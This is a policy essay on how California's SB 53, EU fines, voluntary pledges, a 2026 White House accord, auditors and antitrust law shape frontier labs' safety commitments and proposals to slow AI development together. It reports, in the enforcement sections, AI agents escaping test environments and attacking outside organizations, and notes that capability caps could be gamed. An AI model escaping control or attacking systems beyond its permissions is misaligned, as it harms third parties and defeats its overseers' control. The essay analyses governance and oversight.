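Under SB 53, a large lab can owe a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so the state enforces rules that the lab writes. This makes a promise in a framework more valuable to the public than it was when a lab risked only criticism for breaking it, but also riskier for the lab to make. The state can easily enforce a promise to test every model for six weeks, but it would have trouble proving that a lab broke a promise to do only "appropriate" testing.

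The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the new law, by releasing its latest coding model. OpenAI disputed this. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, so the group could not sue.

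Labs can limit the risk by keeping separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary policy, as OpenAI does. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Splitting the documents can be honest and useful, because it lets a lab try out ambitious promises without making each one a legal duty. But it may also move the most demanding promises out of the law's reach. It isn't clear how a court would treat a promise in the voluntary document.

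There is less evidence that the law made labs weaken their pledges. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after the penalties began, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, since well before the legislature passed SB 53. The reasons he gave concerned competitors and security, and Anthropic had supported the bill. OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals in April 2025, before SB 53 existed in its final form and four months before the EU's duties began. Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks in April 2026, after California's law took effect. But Google DeepMind tightened its security standard in the same revision, which a lab worried mainly about legal exposure would have had little reason to do.

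A lab can also revise a promise before breaking it, and SB 53 then requires only that it publish a justification. A careless lab is therefore more likely to face a penalty than one that deliberately weakens its promises, although staff and critics can challenge the published justification.

A company that made fewer specific promises would still face some legal risk. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with assurances about its safety practices. The suit relies on consumer law that applies to any business, and a company can face legal trouble under that law for a vague boast in a blog post.

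### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also weaken the norm it is meant to support. The best-known evidence comes from day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes picked up their children late and a teacher had to wait. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten centers for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of them introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine.

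In the six centers that fined late parents, the number of late parents rose and settled at roughly twice its earlier level, while the other centers saw no such change. When the six centers dropped the fine in the 17th week, lateness stayed high. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that a payment or penalty weakens a motive people already had.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have feared that a center would do something serious about lateness, such as refusing to keep their child, until the fine showed them that the worst consequence was small. Or they may have stopped seeing the teacher's extra time as a favor they shouldn't abuse and started seeing it as a service they could buy.

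The same thing can happen in the five-lab model. Suppose publishing costs each lab 3 and all five publish, because each gains 1 directly and 3 in standing. A new law adds a penalty of 0.5 for not publishing. But people now see publication as a matter between labs and regulators, so the standing a lab gains falls from 3 to 1. Publishing is then worth 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 to each lab, and all five stop. A penalty of 1 would be just enough to keep them publishing. If lawmakers later repealed the penalty and standing didn't recover, publishing would be worth 2, and the labs would be further from cooperating than before the law.

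Labs differ from the parents in ways that make this less likely. The centers added the fine to a parent's bill, and nobody else needed to know. California can collect a penalty only through a public lawsuit, and a lab that lost would have to explain itself to staff, customers and investors. The length of recent system cards also suggests that labs don't yet treat the legal minimum as their whole obligation. Incident reporting may be more vulnerable, because the legal threshold is very high and a lab could come to think it needn't tell anyone about incidents below it.

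### When a rule strengthens a norm

A law can instead strengthen a norm if it reinforces the two beliefs that sustain the norm in Bicchieri's account, that others comply and that they expect everyone to comply. In Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's public-goods experiments, published in 2000, contributions fell over time when players could not punish free riders and rose when they could. Conditional cooperators are more willing to contribute if they don't expect others to exploit them.

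This works only if labs can see that their rivals comply. Anyone can check whether a system card is missing, but other labs can't see confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services, so those reports may inform the state without reassuring rivals. The penalty also has to matter to the lab most tempted to defect, and California's clause doesn't cover smaller developers. A foreign lab whose models anyone can download may be hard to penalize, whatever its size.

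Labs are less likely to stop at the legal minimum if the law leaves room for them to do better and get credit for it. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, disclosures beyond its minimum. It also requires each large lab to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If several labs began giving outside testers two months with each model, for example, and this became the accepted standard, the others would have to address it in a public document. The law can therefore help a new norm spread, but only after labs have created it.

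### Enforcement by December 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the EU has been able to impose the fines described in the European Commission's *Article 101*. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* shows that a company can be fined for breaking the AI Act's rules, giving misleading information, or refusing the Commission access to a model. Officials can therefore demand evidence that a lab would not choose to publish.

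In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how their agents had escaped test environments that summer and attacked other organizations (one in OpenAI's case, three in Anthropic's). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the inquiry as the law's first test. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, so the investigations were still at the planning stage.

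Their success may depend on an exemption for research. The Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could count as failures to do so. If the exemption applies, the EU would have little power over a lab's most dangerous experiments until the lab put the model on sale.

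California sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint's heading cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state is asking a court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation of the unfair competition law, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.

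The total penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If a court found that each defendant committed one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading statement, the total would be far larger. The court orders could matter more to OpenAI than either sum, because they might change how it tests its models.

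By the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, about a third of the number it admitted to the state. SB 53 apparently required few or none of these disclosures. The norm of disclosure produced them, but the total came out only through an investigation. California still accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

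The case may make other labs more careful with their agents, but also more cautious about what they disclose, since part of California's evidence came from OpenAI's own reports. A wider legal duty to report would reduce this caution about disclosure, because a lab could no longer lower its risk by staying silent.

### Federal bills and the threat to state laws

The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in September 2026, when Mission Local described the gaps in SB 53. One proposal that month, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives, would require leading labs to admit outside evaluators into their development process, rather than just describe outside testing. OpenAI backed the bill, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

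Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, warned that evaluators alone can't change a company's behavior. In her view, that would also require common measurement standards, a duty for labs to fix what evaluators find, and clear rules on who is responsible for what. Otherwise a lab could let evaluators in, get a bad result and release the model anyway.

Other federal efforts have aimed to remove state rules. In May 2025 congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). Congress rejected it in July. Later that year some lawmakers tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill, and 36 state attorneys general objected. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge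 state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 was still in force a year later. But Congress could override SB 53 with a stricter or weaker national rule, or without setting any rule in its place. Removing it without a replacement would not necessarily return labs to where they were in 2024. The Haifa parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed. Similarly, labs that had come to see publishing as a legal chore might be slow to resume it as a duty to the public.

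## What can labs bind themselves to together?

If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, American labs would be left with their voluntary promises, some of them made jointly. Since 2023 the leading labs have signed three joint safety pledges, none of which carries a penalty. Stronger arrangements are possible, including an industry regulator, shared insurance and an agreed limit on the pace of development. But each needs someone to check on the labs and a penalty for breaking the rules, and American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on.

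### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they promised to test products internally and externally before release, guard against hackers and insiders, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* notes that the commitments were nonbinding and covered only future models more capable than those already available.

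*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies (Apple had joined in 2024) on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. A company with excellent security could still score zero if it kept the details private, but the commitments gave outsiders no way besides public disclosure to tell it from a company that had done nothing.

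Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), made the second pledge in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. The study graded what the frameworks contained, so it can't show whether companies followed them.

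Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul pledge, but in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from either. The pledge imposed no penalty on them, or on the four leading labs that published frameworks and later weakened their promises to hold back. It did give critics a deadline and a document to ask about.

### The accord of September 2026

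On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

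1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

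The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on the board review is weaker: the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem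 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The deadlines make the accord easier to enforce by norm than the 2023 commitments were, because a company either has an auditor on January 1 or doesn't. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and each company writes its own minimum standards. A company could therefore meet every deadline with weak standards and an audit that had barely started.

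The six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which signed both earlier pledges, or any Chinese or European lab. Contact with the signatories may also be awkward. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. As of August, Nvidia and xAI were not members of the forum.

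### What would make an auditor independent?

The accord requires an independent auditor without defining independence. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, called this a critical gap. She argued that two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, proposes that auditors disclose their business ties to a company before they start, apply defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to outside review of their own work. An auditor should not assess controls it helped design. It needs enough evidence to reach a conclusion and the freedom to report an unfavorable one.

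Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain business from rules that favored accredited auditors. Her criteria are still sensible, and some would exclude firms like hers from particular jobs. But the criteria leave out a harder problem, which outside testers already face. The company normally chooses and pays its own auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of more work.

To remedy this, the labs could pay into a common fund that someone else uses to appoint the auditors, or they could let auditors publish their findings without the lab's permission. Embedded evaluators, whom OpenAI began admitting in November, may understand models better than accountants do, but they have less experience judging whether a company's managers follow their own procedures. Desai thinks that audits need both kinds of expertise.

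### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Besides exchanging warnings, its members pool money for research. In October 2023 the forum and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. Pooling can reduce free riding, because each lab can make its contribution depend on the others'. But the fund is small, and OpenAI may have spent as much on computing power just to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

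Information sharing through the forum works best when a warning helps the recipient without hurting the sender. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, is a harder case. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each described large campaigns by Chinese labs to copy their models this way, often through deceptive accounts. Each American lab sees only part of a campaign, so comparing suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of questions could help all of them block it.

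Labs have done little together to counter distillation, though they have a strong commercial interest in stopping it. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). If lawyers keep labs from discussing even distillation, they are unlikely to approve closer cooperation on safety.

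No outsider checks whether members share what they know, and nothing public suggests that a member is penalized for withholding it. A Chinese lab that stays out of the forum does little harm to this information sharing, since warnings still help the labs that receive them.

### A self-regulator or an insurance pool

Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. Its members' fees fund most of this work, and a firm generally has to be a member to sell securities to the American public. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overrule its decisions.

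An AI equivalent of FINRA could employ specialists at industry salaries and revise its tests faster than a legislature could revise a law. It would inspect labs and either fine those that broke the rules or bar them from selling their models. Congress would have to grant it those powers. If labs set up the body themselves and could leave whenever a rule became expensive, it would resemble the chemical industry's code more than FINRA.

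Such a body could also favor its largest members too much, since they would pay most of the fees and supply much of the expertise. They might push for rules that a new competitor couldn't afford to follow. A lab abroad would have to join if it wanted American customers, as a foreign broker does. But a foreign lab whose models anyone can download might escape this requirement, as it might escape the state laws.

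Mutual insurance would make labs pay for each other's accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs a lab 3 and reduces the expected damage from its models by 10. A lab that had to pay for all the damage it caused would take the precaution. If five labs shared every claim equally, the lab would save only 2, so it wouldn't take the precaution. But the other four labs would save 8 together, so they have good reason to require it as a condition of membership. A mutual insurer therefore needs inspectors to check that members comply. The nuclear industry's insurer relies on inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

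Insurance covers only damage that someone can make a lab pay for, so a lab that expects to win most lawsuits has little reason to buy much coverage. The worst accidents could also cost more than all the labs together could pay. Congress addressed this problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act. After a major accident at any plant, every reactor operator contributes, up to a limit of more than $100 million per reactor. The act also caps the industry's total liability, so the public bears the risk of damage above the cap. If AI labs formed an insurance pool, a foreign lab outside it would pay no premiums and could charge less for its models, unless countries required insurance from every lab that sold there.

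### Which agreements are legal?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. A joint pause may look like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

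The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead has examined how the risk varies with the details. The table combines his two articles, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), and includes some inference about the milder cases.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One lab decides by itself to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
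| Labs share test methods or test each other's public models | Fairly low | A court would probably apply the rule of reason |
| Labs share research on unreleased models | Uncertain | They could learn each other's product plans |
| Each lab hires the same auditor, whose findings can pause them all | Considerable | One lab's failed test holds back its rivals' products |
| Labs sign an agreement to pause | High | A court may treat it as a limit on output |
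| Labs pause because a law requires it | Very low | Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

The rules that would make a pause work would also create legal danger. Labs would need to know what triggers the pause, how to verify that rivals have stopped, and what happens to a lab that cheats. Putting those rules in writing would give a court clear proof of an agreement. A vague understanding between chief executives is legally safer, but labs could abandon it much more easily.

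Labs might argue that a pause protects the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought the product. A lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the actual loss.

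On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. They argue that the labs illegally agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to a lab deciding on its own to slow down. A court would have to decide whether praising a competitor's proposal amounts to agreeing to it. The claim may well fail, but it gives other executives a reason to keep quiet the next time a rival proposes restraint.

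### What guidance or an exemption would change

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on new ones in February 2026. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain which kinds of safety work they consider acceptable. Labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, though a review often takes months.

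The main argument for legislation is that guidance would only describe what federal officials intend to do, so customers and state governments could still sue. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where companies were afraid to warn competitors about hackers. The agencies issued reassuring guidance in 2014, and when that proved insufficient, Congress passed an exemption in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats.

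In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. It would also let them agree to delay training or releasing models to reduce those dangers.

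Companies planning a joint delay would first have to notify the Justice Department and describe the danger and the proposed restriction, but they would not need its approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the overall danger, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

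The bill could help labs agree on smaller steps than a pause. A recent executive order calls for labs to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new models before release. A lab that offered 90 days alone would lose two months to its rivals, as Just Security points out, but the labs could offer 90 days together. This is conditional cooperation, and the bill would make it legal for the labs to agree in writing that each will offer 90 days if the others do.

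The exemption would not make labs keep an agreement, however. They would have to write penalties into a contract and find someone to check compliance. The bill would also keep the notices to the Justice Department secret, so customers, staff and critics might not know about a delay. If they didn't know, they could not object if a lab broke it or if the labs were using it to protect their profits.

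People disagree about how much antitrust law holds the labs back. The article in Just Security calls antitrust law a central obstacle, but it was written by people who helped develop the legislation. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks without an exemption (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Both sides could be right if the law allows shared research and testing but not a binding slowdown.

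The administration is suspicious of the labs' motives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" means making it harder for newcomers to compete. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in the Washington Monthly.

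Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation, but few of them want an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most panelists opposed one and many favored guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for rules that restrict competition. Another thought that AI developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, so the government should regulate them directly. The panelists are anonymous and the Chamber, a business lobby, chose them, so their answers show the range of opinion better than they show how common each view is.

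### Proposals to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted an agreement to include labs in several countries and to specify what would start and end a pause and who would settle disputes. These conditions are demanding, but they follow from the result that a pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab near the frontier.

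Amodei's essay of September 12 was more concrete. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each lab, with office space, access badges and company laptops. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. Amodei also wanted the labs to agree, with governments' help, on common safety standards and limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".

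The evaluators could do the checking, because they would see whether a training run had started, which rivals can't see from outside. But if the same evaluators worked in several labs and told each one whether the others had kept to a limit, they would start to resemble the shared auditor in the table, with the same legal risk. The proposal also leaves open who would penalize a lab for exceeding the limit. Without a law or a contract, the penalty would be that the lab's reputation suffered and its rivals stopped keeping to the limit.

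On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Labs could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. One advantage over a fixed pause is that a lab can shorten the wait by doing better safety work.

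The plan needs a way to measure ability that every lab accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If the words that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and labs can calculate it before a model has learned to do anything dangerous with its knowledge.

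Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that such a limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produces agents. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

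A combination of measures would be harder to manipulate. It could include tests of hacking, biology and AI research, with an outside evaluator choosing some of the questions after training ends. But the more measures an agreement includes, the more labs can dispute when one of them is close to the limit and a rival is about to release a model. Kaplan's willingness to publish figures is a useful first step, because labs can compare measures before any of them has to give up a product.

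American labs could slow down alone and still stay ahead of Chinese labs for a limited time. Meserole testified that similar abilities now appear in foreign models 4 to 6 months after they appear in American ones, compared with 12 to 18 months in the past. If the lead is 5 months and foreign labs keep their present speed, the lead would last 5 months if American labs stopped completely, 10 months if they worked at half speed, and 25 months at 80 percent speed. The lead would last longer if foreign labs depend on copying American models, because they would have less to copy. A moderate slowdown is therefore more realistic than a full stop for labs that refuse to fall behind, though it also gives safety researchers less extra time for each new level of ability.

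Amodei suggested several levels of agreement with China. He thought the most achievable was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. He compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. Inspectors could count missile silos by satellite, but they would need access to a lab's computers to learn how quickly its models were improving.
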